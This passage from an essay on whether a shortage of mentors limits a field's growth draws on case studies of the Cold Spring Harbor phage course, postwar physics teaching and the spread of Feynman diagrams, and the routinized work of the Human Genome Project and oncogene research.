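The single-step growth curve was a central technique. The researcher mixes phages with bacteria, waits a few minutes for the phages to attach, and dilutes the mixture so heavily that phages released later will rarely meet another bacterium. The researcher then plates a sample every few minutes. The number of plaques stays level until the bacteria burst, then rises to a new level. The time before the rise is how long a phage takes to multiply, and dividing the second level by the first gives the average number of new phages from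 each infected bacterium.

Once Adams had written the methods down in a review, people could learn some of what the course taught without taking it. Delbrück called the review easily the most cited paper in phage research. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits published laboratory manuals with extending the influence of the phage course and its successors.

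Adams took the course in 1946 and then taught it every summer but two until his death in 1956. He became a mentor in about one year, compared with eight in the doctoral example, but he was already a trained scientist, and teaching known experiments is easier than supervising research. Delbrück could then leave the course to others, and in the early 1950s he left phage research altogether.

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) wrote in its annual report that it believed its summer courses taught more than technique, and that students often learned "what was important to do" and went home to do it. This would be remarkable, since many people think that research taste takes years to acquire. But it was the laboratory's opinion of its own courses, and in the same passage the laboratory said that it needed to choose bright students and asked whether the existing courses were still worthwhile.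 The phage course ended two years later, after 26 summers. Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, writes that new genetic techniques led to a successor in the mid-1970s, Advanced Bacterial Genetics.

### How many researchers it produced

Well over 400 people took the course between 1945 and 1970. The National Academy of Sciences memoir reports that about 130 attended the first ten courses and at least 30 of them became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is 23 per cent, or three people a year from classes of about 13.

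Delbrück wrote in 1958 that many students came from related fields and used the course to learn to read phage papers critically, so the other 77 per cent were not necessarily failures. The course may have helped phage research by giving it informed readers in genetics and biochemistry, even if they never worked on phages.

A rough calculation shows how little teaching this may have taken. Suppose the course lasted three weeks and took 150 hours of one instructor's time, which is less than 12 hours for each student and 50 hours for each one who became a recognised researcher. A doctoral supervisor who gives a student two hours a week, 45 weeks a year, spends 450 hours in five years. If a quarter of such students become mentors, as in the doctoral example, each new mentor takes 1,800 hours. Even if the course needed three full-time instructors, it would have taken 150 hours for each recognised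 researcher, a twelfth of the time doctoral supervision takes for each new mentor.

The comparison makes the course look more efficient than it was, because a recognised researcher is not always a mentor and most of the students had done their doctorates elsewhere. Physics and biochemistry departments had already put in the 450 hours, so the course only had to teach trained researchers to work on phage. A course for beginners, as some in AI safety are, could not expect to produce researchers in so few hours.

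We also can't tell from the numbers whether the course caused the careers. People who gave up part of a summer to learn about phages were already interested in them, and some would have joined the field anyway. The memoir claims only that their interest "must at least have been confirmed". Comparing the students with equally able applicants who did not get a place would give stronger evidence. If half of the 30 would have joined without the course, it added one or two researchers a year. The teaching time per added researcher would then be twice as high, but still small.

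### How fast the field grew

Delbrück held the first phage meeting in Nashville in 1947, and eight people attended. He estimated that by 1958 perhaps 100 people were doing basic phage research. If the eight were the whole field in 1947, it doubled about every three years. Some researchers surely missed the meeting, but even if there were 20 in 1947, the field doubled in less than five years, compared with nearly nine in the doctoral example.

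Attendance at later meetings would overstate the size of the field. Cobb (2013) writes that 272 scientists came to Cold Spring Harbor for a symposium on viruses in June 1953, and hundreds attended the annual phage meetings in later years. Delbrück counted only about 100 people in the field in 1958, so many attendees must have worked on something else.

If the number of mentors doubled every three years, as the field did, and phage researchers trained students at the rate in the doctoral example, the growth equation implies that lateral entry would have had to add about 23 per cent to the number of mentors each year. Three recruits a year from the course would have been enough for a field with 13 mentors, but not for one with 50. The course could therefore explain much of the growth in the 1940s and less of it later, when the field would have needed more people from other routes.

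The careers of the course's students also suggest that it was not the only way into the field. If all 30 recognised researchers from the first ten courses worked on phages in 1958, they made up only about three tenths of the field. Their share could be higher, because 30 is a minimum, or lower, because some of the 30 were bacterial geneticists who may not have worked on phages. Engineering and Science goes too far in calling the course the "sine qua non" for anyone who wanted to count as a phage biologist.

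### Apprenticeship after the course

Many phage researchers spent months or years in one of a few laboratories, whether or not they had taken the course. Delbrück moved to Caltech in 1947, and his laboratory there became the most important. The National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993), another part of the memoir, gives several examples.

| Researcher | Before phage research | Where he trained | Afterwards |
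|---|---|---|---|
| James Watson | Biology student | Doctorate under Luria, from 1947 | Co-discovered the structure of DNA at Cambridge |
| Jean Weigle | Head of the physics institute at Geneva | Caltech, from about 1949 | Took phage research back to Geneva |
| Ole Maaløe | Scientist at Copenhagen University | Caltech, from about 1949 | Contributed to phage research in Copenhagen |
| Élie Wollman | Scientist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris | Caltech | Worked on lysogeny in Paris |

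About half of the recruits to phage research before 1953 came from the physical sciences. Some had read *What Is Life?*, a book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger that discussed Delbrück's early ideas about the gene. Like Weigle, the physical scientists knew how to do research but had to learn which biological problems were worth studying.

Delbrück seems to have taught mainly by criticism. In 1949, when much of the group spent the summer at Caltech, he held seminars several times a week and insisted that results fit into a clear hypothesis. The electron microscopist Thomas Anderson remembered him more as a critic, sometimes a merciless one, than as a guide. Delbrück also took colleagues to Caltech's marine laboratory, locked them up and told them to write. They criticised one another's drafts, and after three days each had a finished paper. Because his colleagues did part of the criticism,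 he could help several people at once.

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied the phage group in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972) to understand how new specialties form, and he built a general account on this work. In that account, as summarised in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, researchers with a shared programme gather at one institution, their students become successful in their own right, and the work spreads because one institution can no longer contain it. The careers in the table fit this pattern. Most groups never succeed, according to the same summary, so the phage group is unusual and its methods might not work as well elsewhere.

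After Wollman visited Caltech, many American phage researchers spent time at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. As people trained at Caltech set up elsewhere, the field gained new places to train and no longer depended on the time of two or three founders.

### Participants' histories and their critics

Much of what people know about the phage group comes from its own members. Cairns, Stent and Watson (1966) write in the preface to their edited volume, *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, that a visit to Cold Spring Harbor changed the direction of many contributors' research. *The Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course (1945-1970)* (Susman, 1995) is a remembrance written for the fiftieth anniversary of the first course. These accounts are good evidence of what participants valued, but people who owe their careers to a course may overestimate its effect, and those who took it and left the field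 rarely write such accounts.

Historians have criticised this kind of history for decades. In a 1982 review of a memorial volume for the French biologist Jacques Monod, Pnina Abir-Am wrote about how scientists construct myths around their heroes. Arun describes the 1966 book as more a celebration of Delbrück than an account of molecular biology's origins. She praises the historian William Summers for including less famous members of the group and work in other countries, but finds it odd that his subtitle still calls the group the founders of molecular biology.

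Other places also contributed a great deal to molecular biology. Watson had trained as a phage researcher, but he and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge, using chemistry and X-ray evidence, which were not the phage group's specialities. In Paris, André Lwoff and his colleagues explained lysogeny. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes British experts who in 1968 defined molecular biology as describing living cells in chemical and physical terms, which covers far more than phage genetics. Creager, in *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group*, notes that recent histories pay more attention to instruments and materials, such as the radioactive phosphorus researchers used to follow genetic material from parent phages to their offspring.

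Money mattered too. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for Delbrück's move to the United States in 1937. He then joined a phage project that the Caltech biochemist Emory Ellis had started in order to study the role of viruses in cancer. Creager (2010) points out in *The paradox of the phage group* that polio and cancer charities supported virus research generously before the federal government did, and that a polio charity funded Delbrück's later work at Caltech. Universities also wanted phage researchers. In 1946 Delbrück had senior job offers from four institutions, and Vanderbilt University, his employer, promised him everything he wanted if he stayed.

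The dispute over who founded molecular biology hardly affects the evidence on mentors, which depends on how fast phage research itself grew. The funding history strengthens that evidence, because the field had few mentors but apparently no great shortage of money or posts, so a limit set by mentors should have been easiest to see there. The field grew quickly anyway, and the Nobel Prizes suggest that its best work was very good. This counts against the strong form of the claim for fields that can recruit trained scientists and teach them with fast, standard experiments.

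Delbrück's next project suggests that a good teacher and an intensive course are not enough to make a field grow. In the 1950s he took up *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, as a simple way to study how living things sense their surroundings. From 1965 he organised eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor over twelve years. Each lasted about two months, and together they attracted more than 100 people. *Phycomyces* research remained a small specialty, even though it had the same leader and laboratory as phage research. Phages had also offered unusually quick answers to a question many scientists already cared about.

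## Physics training after 1945 and the spread of Feynman diagrams

The phage course had small classes, and most of its students already knew how to do research. After 1945, American physics departments took in beginners and gave them their whole training, yet physics also grew quickly. This makes physics a good case for asking whether a large field can train more people by changing how it teaches, instead of waiting for more mentors.

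*The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) reports that graduate enrolment in physics doubled every 6.24 years on average until the late 1960s. This was faster than the doubling time of 8.9 years that the growth equation gave in the doctoral example. The number of new doctorates rose even faster at first. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, the historian David Kaiser (2012) calculates that it doubled every 13 years between 1890 and 1941, but every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. Part of this rise was probably recovery from the war. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) described how enrolment had collapsed when students left for the armed forces or for projects such as radar and the atomic bomb. The yearly number of doctorates later levelled off, rose again after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and peaked in 1971.

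Neither money nor jobs limited the growth of physics for most of this period. Kaiser cites the historian Paul Forman's finding that American funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the war. Until the mid-1960s, more employers than job seekers registered with the placement service of the American Institute of Physics. If a shortage of mentors sets a hard limit on growth, that limit should have been visible during these years.

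Some of the new places were in new departments. The number of universities granting physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. But at its average growth rate, enrolment would have increased about sevenfold between 1950 and 1968, so the average department must have more than doubled in size. Departments also hired more professors, so we can't infer from this how many students each professor supervised, but it does mean that many taught much larger classes.

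### How larger classes changed the teaching

In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) examined how professors taught quantum mechanics to new graduate students. Quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter and light behave at the scale of atoms, predicts only the probabilities of outcomes. A teacher can spend time on what this means or go straight to calculating the probabilities.

In the 1930s, J. Robert Oppenheimer taught about two dozen students at a time at Berkeley and discussed interpretation at length before reaching the first practical calculation. Examiners at Caltech asked students to discuss the nature of observation. Students there kept shared notebooks of exam questions, and in 1953 one who had prepared from the old entries complained that analysing paradoxes had been "of no use in the exam", which had asked for standard calculations. By the mid-1950s, written examinations at Stanford,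 Chicago, MIT and elsewhere had also shifted from discussion to standard calculations.

By then a typical first-year graduate course in quantum mechanics had 40 to 60 students, and those at Berkeley and MIT had over 100. Some departments still had small classes, so Kaiser could compare lecture notes across departments in the same decade. In classes three times as large, the share of time spent on conceptual or philosophical questions was about a fifth as large. He warned in his lecture against reading these figures too precisely.

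Kaiser also considered other explanations. Physicists had not answered these questions, which are still open today, so that could not be why they stopped asking them. Urgent war work might have taught physicists to care only about results, but some veterans of the wartime projects kept teaching in the old way. Lothar Nordheim, who had directed the physics division at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, discussed the strangeness of the theory in the first lecture of his 1950 course for a dozen students at Duke University. Industrial employers did not seem to be responsible either, because the kind of course students had taken did not predict where they found jobs.

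Class size is the most plausible explanation left, but large and small departments may have differed in other ways. For example, professors who enjoyed philosophical questions may have preferred small departments.

Evidence from after 1970, when enrolment fell, supports the same conclusion. Kaiser and his assistants went through about 6,000 homework problems in graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics. About 10 per cent of the problems asked for a written discussion while enrolment was growing, but the share reached almost 50 per cent in books published soon after enrolment collapsed. Stanford had used a true-or-false qualifying examination for almost 20 years, but when its student numbers fell by more than half, it introduced a new examination that was 40 per cent essay questions. The Stanford evidence is more convincing than the textbooks, because a book published soon after the collapse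 was probably begun while classes were still large. Both changes also came when much else in American universities was changing.

### What physics gained and lost

Around 1940, many American physicists earned doctorates without taking a course in quantum mechanics. After the war, departments required at least one, so the typical student probably learned more quantum mechanics than before, even though few had a course as rich as Oppenheimer's.

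Students lost practice in questions that have no standard answer. Kaiser describes the change as a move towards training skilled calculators, but he does not think it was simply a mistake. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he declines to condemn the pragmatic approach of teachers such as Enrico Fermi and Richard Feynman, and writes that there has never been one best way to teach physics.

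This evidence concerns lectures and examinations, which is its main limitation for the mentor-scarcity claim. A lecturer can teach 100 students in the same time as 25, and standard calculations are quicker to mark than essays. Students acquire research taste mostly through thesis supervision, which is harder to expand.

One case suggests that supervision changed too. In the 1950s, Berkeley refused tenure to Roland Good, an assistant professor interested in the foundations of quantum theory. According to Kaiser, the department wrote in its reports that Good was a productive researcher and an effective teacher, but objected that his topic did not supply problems its many doctoral students could finish. Selecting professors this way can let each mentor train more students, but those students will tend to work on questions that somebody already knows how to divide into theses, and counting doctorates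 or papers would not reveal this loss.

Physicists also became more specialised. Before the war, departments expected doctoral students to know the whole of physics, but most dropped this expectation soon afterwards. The main American journal, the Physical Review, grew from fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 to more than 30,000 in 1974, and in 1970 it split into four journals because few readers could use all of it. Growth had made it harder to judge research as well as to train researchers. The journal's editor, Samuel Goudsmit, began with one full-time assistant and two secretaries, and by the time he retired it employed ten full-time editors with physics doctorates. According to Kaiser, Goudsmit admitted in 1966 that his office now did many things "by routine rather than by human judgment".

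### How Feynman diagrams spread

Feynman diagrams make it possible to trace a single new skill through this growing field. In the 1940s, physicists could not exactly solve the equations of quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrically charged particles, so they tried to add up a series of corrections. Most of the terms were infinite, and the infinities cancelled only if the terms were grouped correctly. The simplest corrections involve about ten terms, but more precise calculations can involve nearly a thousand. Feynman represented each term with a drawing in which lines stand for particles and the points where they meet stand for interactions. A set of rules turns each drawing into a formula. Freeman Dyson then showed how to use the diagrams to organise the whole series and remove the infinities.

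Kaiser used letters, lecture notes, publications and interviews to trace who had learned Feynman diagrams from whom. Almost everyone who used the diagrams in research had first had repeated contact with other users. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues know of only one case in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union in which a few physicists learned to use them from articles or textbooks alone. Collins found much the same with the TEA laser.

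Junior physicists could teach the diagrams too. More than 80 per cent of early adopters in each country were graduate students or postdocs when they began using them, and they often learned from one another. Someone who had mastered the technique could teach it without waiting years to become a mentor. This makes the diagrams much easier to spread than the ability to choose good problems.

Some senior physicists even hindered the spread of the diagrams. Oppenheimer was sceptical and for several weeks blocked Dyson's efforts to win over colleagues in Princeton, until another physicist intervened. In the early 1950s, Lev Landau allowed no discussion of the diagrams in his Moscow seminar.

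Contact between countries also affected how fast the diagrams spread. Japanese physicists began visiting Princeton in 1948, and a new association of particle theorists in Japan spread the technique through its newsletter. The Cold War had cut off informal contact between American and Soviet physicists just before the diagrams appeared, and Soviet physicists adopted them at a comparable rate only after long visits began in 1955. Later in the 1950s, new textbooks taught the diagrams, so students could in principle learn them without knowing an expert.

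### A model of contagion

Bettencourt and colleagues tested whether models of infectious disease could reproduce this spread. They went through the main physics journal in each country page by page and counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams, from 1949 to 1954 in the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 in the Soviet Union. Their fullest model divides physicists into four groups:

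- Susceptible physicists (S) have not yet encountered the diagrams but could learn them.
- Incubating physicists (E) have encountered the diagrams but do not yet use them.
- Adopters (I) use the diagrams and can interest others in them.
- Sceptics (Z) have rejected the diagrams and may persuade others to do the same.

A simpler version leaves out the sceptics. If N is the total number of physicists in the model, the numbers incubating and adopting change each year by:

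dE/dt = β·S·I/N − ε·E − μ·E

dI/dt = ε·E − μ·I

Here β is the number of people one adopter would interest in a year if everyone were susceptible. It resembles the number of trainees a mentor takes on each year in the growth equation. The average learning time is 1/ε years, and μ is the rate at which people stop using the diagrams or leave the field. New students join the susceptible group each year.

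The reproductive number, R₀, is how many new adopters one adopter would eventually produce in a population of susceptible people:

R₀ = (β/μ) · ε/(ε + μ)

The ratio β/μ is the number of people an adopter interests over a career, and ε/(ε + μ) is the share of them who finish learning. In the best fit for the United States, β is 1.04, μ is 0.025 and ε is 0.257. An adopter therefore interests about 42 people over a 40-year career, and about 38 of them become adopters.

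The table compares three models. The error is the average difference between the model's number of authors and the real number. Each reproductive number is an average over many solutions that fit the data well, shown with its standard deviation.

| Model | Error (US / Japan / USSR) | R₀, US | R₀, Japan | R₀, USSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning delay | 2.8 / 1.8 / 1.5 | 7 ± 2 | 17 ± 4 | 6 ± 2 |
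| Learning delay | 2.0 / 1.6 / 1.4 | 23 ± 6 | 105 ± 35 | 56 ± 29 |
| Delay, sceptics and repeated contact | 1.5 / 1.6 / 1.4 | 15 ± 2 | 65 ± 14 | 25 ± 11 |

Adding a delay reduces the American error from 2.8 to 2.0 because the model can then match the uneven growth in the number of authors, which rose quickly in 1949, slowed down and then accelerated again in 1950. A model with a delay can reproduce this pattern if a group of people was already learning the diagrams at the start, because they publish first and the people they teach publish later. The models with and without a delay each have seven adjustable quantities, so the better fit is not merely due to having more of them.

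The further fall to 1.5 is less impressive. It requires a model with both sceptics and an additional effect, in which contact with adopters helps people already learning to finish sooner. This model has twelve adjustable quantities and includes the simpler delay model as a special case, so it can't fit worse than the simpler model, and for the Soviet Union it fits no better.

The estimated learning times are unreliable measures of how long apprenticeships lasted. The simpler delay model gives three to four years for the United States, but only five to six months for Japan and seven to eight months for the Soviet Union. Bettencourt and colleagues find the short estimates surprising, because most of the authors were graduate students who typically trained for a few years before publishing.

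The standard deviations also greatly understate the uncertainty in the reproductive numbers, which change severalfold from one model to another. The numbers depend heavily on how long people go on using the diagrams, which six years of data cannot show. The best fit to the American data puts this at 40 years, the longest the researchers allowed, though Feynman himself was working almost entirely on another subject by 1953.

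In all three models, the average estimate of β is three to five times higher in Japan than in the United States. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this mainly to how Japanese physicists organised themselves to share information, but they also note that researchers in Japan had already developed similar methods. Under either explanation, the number of people one expert can teach in a year depends on the learners and their institutions as well as on the expert.

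### The collapse of physics jobs

American physics stopped growing because there were too few jobs. The figures below show how many people looked for work, and how many jobs employers offered, through the physicists' meetings and placement service. The 1971 figures come from Kaiser and the others from the optics society Optica.

| Year | Job seekers | Posts | Seekers per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | nearly 1,000 | 253 | about 4 |
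| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 20 |

Employers also hired in other ways, so there were certainly more than 53 jobs for physicists in 1971. But the same service had listed more jobs than applicants only a few years earlier, when many of the 1971 graduates were starting their doctorates.

The Department of Defense, which had paid for much of physics training, began to doubt that basic research on campuses was worth the money. At the same time, students protested against military funding, the government stopped exempting graduate students from the draft, and federal budgets for defence and education shrank. The number of new physics doctorates fell by 47 per cent between its peak and 1980, compared with 8 per cent for all fields together.

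Kaiser compares the boom to a speculative bubble. In the 1950s, officials and journalists repeated a claim that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many graduates in science and engineering as the United States. The figure came from a careful report, but included engineering, agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. In physics, the same report showed the United States ahead by two to one. After Sputnik, physicists and politicians used the supposed gap to win support for a law that paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships over four years. The fellowships increased the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by about 70 per cent.

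Graduate enrolment in physics rose and fell again a generation later. From 1986, the National Science Foundation warned that the United States would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010, but its study had not considered employers' demand for them. Enrolment climbed almost back to its late-1960s peak, then fell sharply after the Cold War ended. By 2002 the yearly number of physics doctorates was 26 per cent below its 1990s peak.

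## Genome sequencing and the routinization of research

American physics departments coped with growth by teaching standard calculations to large classes, but each doctoral student still needed a supervisor. Some fields have reduced even this need by routinizing research, or turning it into defined steps that people without a researcher's training can carry out. A few researchers design the procedure, and technicians and machines follow it. The field then does more research with the same number of mentors, but it doesn't gain new ones, because people don't learn to choose problems by following a procedure.

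Particle physicists were already making parts of their research routine in the 1950s. A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and a large one produced far more photographs than physicists had time to examine. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison describes how laboratories such as Luis Alvarez's at Berkeley hired scanners, mostly women without physics degrees, to read the photographs. Physicists taught them which patterns of tracks to look for, the scanners found and measured these, and computers did the calculations. This let the physicists concentrate on interpreting the results.

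The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, used the same approach on a much larger scale.

### Sequencing as a craft

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, and sequencing means working out their order. In the late 1970s, sequencing was work for a doctoral thesis. The sociologist Joan Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), quotes the Nobel lecture of Walter Gilbert, who helped invent one of the first practical methods. To show how easy the method was, Gilbert described giving a gene to a student who had never sequenced DNA. The student sequenced about 1,000 bases in seven months. Six months later, he had sequenced the rest of a small loop of DNA and finished his thesis.

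By the mid-1980s the best-equipped laboratories could sequence about 1,000 bases a day, according to *The Human Genome Project* (2003) by Francis Collins, Michael Morgan and Aristides Patrinos, who managed the project for its main funders. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so one such laboratory would have needed more than 8,000 years to read it once, and a thousand would have needed about eight years. If the only way to sequence faster had been to train more people like Gilbert's student, a shortage of mentors could have stopped the project.

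### The worm as a pilot

The project tested its methods on smaller genomes first. John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St Louis began work on a nematode worm with a three-year pilot to sequence 3 per cent of its genome, or about 3 million bases. They easily exceeded this target. Sulston recalls in *The Common Thread* (2002) that other pilot projects, on bacteria, yeast, fruit flies and parts of human chromosomes, were producing much less.

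People who could set up a productive sequencing operation were very scarce, even though the work was becoming easier. In 1991 an investor tried to hire Sulston and Waterston to run a sequencing company. James Watson, then head of NIH's genome programme, was so alarmed that he went to see the head of Britain's Medical Research Council and then Sulston. Only months earlier, Watson had said that "virtually any monkey" could do automated sequencing. This view is consistent with his alarm, because a person can follow a working procedure without being able to create one.

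Watson's visit helped persuade British funders to pay for more sequencing. The Medical Research Council provided £10 million for the worm, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, agreed to fund a new laboratory near Cambridge, the Sanger Centre. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the project, reports that by August 1993 Sulston and Waterston had sequenced over 2 million consecutive bases of worm DNA.

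The Sanger Centre's staff grew from 15 to 80 in the year after it moved to its new site in April 1993. At the rate in the earlier doctoral example, a field would need more than 21 years to grow by the same factor. Sulston cared more about practical competence than qualifications. He advertised in the local newspaper and hired people ranging from school leavers to a philosophy graduate.

These recruits must have learned their jobs in months at most, far less time than a doctoral apprenticeship takes. In spring 1994 most of the staff had been there for less than a year, yet the centre stayed within about six months of its five-year plan, and Sulston attributes that delay to moving in later than the plan assumed.

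For leaders, Sulston relied on people with experience. He brought sequencers from his old laboratory and recruited David Bentley, a human geneticist at a London hospital, because nobody on the worm team knew enough about human DNA. Seven people managed the centre, so each was responsible for about ten others, compared with four trainees per mentor in the doctoral example. They did not manage very well at first, and when a survey of about a hundred staff showed a low opinion of their management, they added levels to the hierarchy. The centre had outgrown its managers' experience, a problem Edith Penrose described, but it kept growing while they learned.

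### Dividing up the work

According to Sulston, whom Collins and colleagues quote, "at first everyone did everything". The large centres soon gave each step to different people. Herena (1999), in *Application of Manufacturing Tools to the DNA Sequencing Process*, describes the steps at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, where he spent an internship in 1998:

1. In mapping, staff take a piece of DNA about 100,000 bases long and establish where in the genome it belongs.
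2. In cloning, they break the piece into fragments of 2,000 to 2,500 bases and put these into viruses or bacteria, which copy them.
3. In sequencing, they purify the copies, attach fluorescent dyes and run them through machines that read about 800 bases at a time. Software then uses the overlaps between readings to reassemble the piece.
4. In finishing, they look for gaps and doubtful stretches, and choose a laboratory technique to resolve each one.

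One piece required about 2,400 samples. Many of the fragments were carried in a phage, and a technician collected them by touching plaques with a toothpick or similar tool. Students on the Cold Spring Harbor course had learned to grow and interpret plaques as part of becoming phage researchers, but at Whitehead picking plaques was one task on a production line.

Each group of staff had its own manager, usually a scientist with a doctorate or master's degree. The main sequencing operation had eleven technicians under two senior technicians, who reported to a laboratory supervisor. The Sanger Centre also organised its teams by step of the work. *Nematode Functional Genomics*, an interview with two of its scientists, mentions a team responsible for preparing about 10,000 pieces of human DNA for sequencing.

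Better machines let each technician produce more. In the mid-1990s, a 12-hour run read 250 bases from each of 36 samples, or 9,000 bases, according to a scientist's recollection in Inside Precision Medicine. By 1998, Whitehead's machines could read about 800 bases from each of up to 96 samples in the same time, or roughly 77,000 bases. The machines also reduced the need for training. Fujimura writes that operators of the automated sequencers of 1986 needed to know only which chemicals to put in.

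Some steps were hard to make routine. At Whitehead, the share of new pieces that passed every test in the cloning step fell from 37 per cent in September 1998 to 16 per cent in October. Herena and the staff never found out exactly why, but they found that technicians had skipped some of the control samples that would have helped to locate the fault. In a small trial of a new way to break up the DNA, 10 pieces out of 11 passed. The solution was a better procedure, which somebody had to invent, and adding technicians to follow the old one would have achieved little.

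Finishing limited the output of the whole centre, even though Herena spent most of his time speeding up the earlier steps. A finisher has to work out what went wrong with a particular stretch of DNA, which is closer to ordinary research. When a field routinizes part of its work, the rest can become the new bottleneck, and experienced people are still scarce there.

Whitehead's technicians also had little chance of becoming researchers. Pay was low at first, and the most skilled people tended to leave. The centre raised wages but decided not to train technicians to improve the process, because it considered that the development team's job. This may have been efficient for sequencing, but it missed a chance to find people who could have designed the next procedure.

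### Output, cost and quality

In late 1998, by Herena's figures, the American project could sequence 90 million bases a year at about 50 cents per finished base. By November 2002, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it was sequencing more than 1,400 million a year at less than 9 cents each. Multiplying output by cost suggests that yearly spending on sequencing roughly tripled while output grew more than fifteenfold. The number of staff almost certainly grew much more slowly than output.

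Growth was uneven. As late as May 1998, reportedly none of the major centres had met its two-year goals. Collins and colleagues write that attempts to raise a centre's output more than two- or threefold in a year nearly always failed. This looks like a limit on how fast an organisation can adjust, but a field that doubled every year would still grow far faster than one that trained its workers through doctorates.

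In 1999 the project set out to break this pattern by increasing output about tenfold within months. Its new sequencing machines worked badly at first, but by January 2000 its 20 centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second. At that speed they could have read 3 billion bases in five weeks, but they had to read each stretch many times to get it right. Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that Waterston attributed the acceleration to the new machines and to competition from Celera, a company that had announced it would sequence the genome itself.

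The "working draft" that the project announced in June 2000 still contained gaps, and the project did not complete the sequence to its full standard until 2003. Celera had planned to skip finishing the sequence altogether. Both groups sped up partly by postponing or avoiding the work that needed the most judgement. This was reasonable because a draft was already useful for finding disease genes, but it makes the acceleration look more impressive than it was.

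Shared standards let funders judge the work without knowing who had done it. The target was 99.99 per cent accuracy, or at most one error in 10,000 bases. Two other centres checked randomly chosen files from each centre, and NIH staff followed everyone's output through weekly reports. In an earlier article also called *The Human Genome Project*, Collins and Fink add that robots made mistakes less likely in repetitive steps.

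These comparisons also showed which centres were falling behind, and NIH stopped funding some of them. Five large centres came to lead the work. Whitehead had aimed for 16 million finished bases in the year to June 1999. A later grant proposal, listed on the website Grantome, set a target of at least 750 million a year at 10 cents each. Concentration suits a field that is short of experienced people, since a few good designers can serve a large operation. The designers can also learn from one another, as the five centres did by taking turns to present improvements on a weekly conference call.

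### A package for cancer researchers

Routinization can also help ordinary laboratories enter a new area without factory-style organization. Fujimura studied how this happened in American cancer research around 1980, when many scientists began to work on oncogenes, altered versions of normal genes that can cause cancer. NIH counted 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in funding in 1983, and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. The number of projects doubled about every 13 months, but this may overstate the growth, because NIH had only just created the category in 1983 and some scientists may have given existing work a fashionable label.

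Fujimura attributes the growth to what she calls a "standardized package" of theory and methods. The theory was that a particular class of genes lay behind many kinds of cancer. The methods were techniques for copying, cutting and reading DNA. Both spread easily because their developers had turned much of the tacit knowledge into manuals, ready-made materials and machines. Separating pieces of DNA by length, for example, required a biologist with "golden hands" until one of these techniques became standard and many laboratories could do it.

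The package also saved the experts' time. At one oncogene laboratory, a technician worked full-time to meet requests for its probes (pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene) until the laboratory gave its stock to a national collection. The British laboratory at the centre of Harry Collins's laser study had faced a similar burden, but it was passing on a skill, which could not be sent by post.

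The theory gave newcomers something to work on. Fujimura calls a problem "doable" if available techniques can tackle it, the laboratory has or can easily get the resources it needs, and the result will satisfy people who matter, such as funders and journal editors. A researcher in an oncogene laboratory described his work as a sequence of obvious steps: identify the protein, clone its gene, then sequence it. A newcomer with a list like this needs much less research taste to start producing results.

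Many of the entrants were already scientists in other fields, and the package made this lateral entry easier. Tumour virologists moved in when their own funding was under attack, and molecular biologists saw a way into cancer research. A senior radiation researcher sent his student to a nearby laboratory, where the student learned the techniques, which the supervisor didn't know himself.

Some scientists thought the results were poor. One senior investigator told Fujimura that young researchers joined the bandwagon because they needed quick data for their next grant, which made their science "more superficial than it should be". Fujimura also heard about a conference where a talk on oncogenes impressed most of the cell biologists, though they could not evaluate the weaknesses in the data. People can apparently use a package to do research before they are able to judge that kind of research.

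As funding for oncogene research grew, other lines of research lost money. The director of the National Cancer Institute said that the institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30 per cent in six years, though he maintained that the reasons were scientific. Ratti and Stoeger raise a related worry that large biology projects may come to determine which questions small laboratories study. They regard it as an open question whether any project has done so.

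### Protein structures at scale

The genome centres' success encouraged NIH to try something similar with proteins. A protein's three-dimensional shape helps to explain what it does, but working out a single shape traditionally took a skilled laboratory months or years. In 2000 NIH began the Protein Structure Initiative, which funded large centres to determine structures with automated equipment. The centres aimed to solve at least one structure in each family of related proteins, so that computers could estimate the shapes of the others.

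The centres produced thousands of structures. In *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006), John-Marc Chandonia and Steven Brenner found that such centres supplied about half of the structures that were the first for their protein family in the year to January 2005. A structure from the most efficient American centre cost about a quarter of their estimate for traditional methods. Supporters could also point to new equipment and techniques that other laboratories adopted.

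Critics answered that many of the structures were of little use. A traditional laboratory usually picks a protein to answer a biological question, whereas the centres often chose proteins that hardly anyone was studying. The biochemist Gregory Petsko called the initiative "an idea whose time has gone" in the title of a 2007 article. Chandonia and Brenner's results partly supported the critics. The best traditional laboratories were about as efficient as the centres, even though they worked on harder proteins, and other scientists cited their papers significantly more often.

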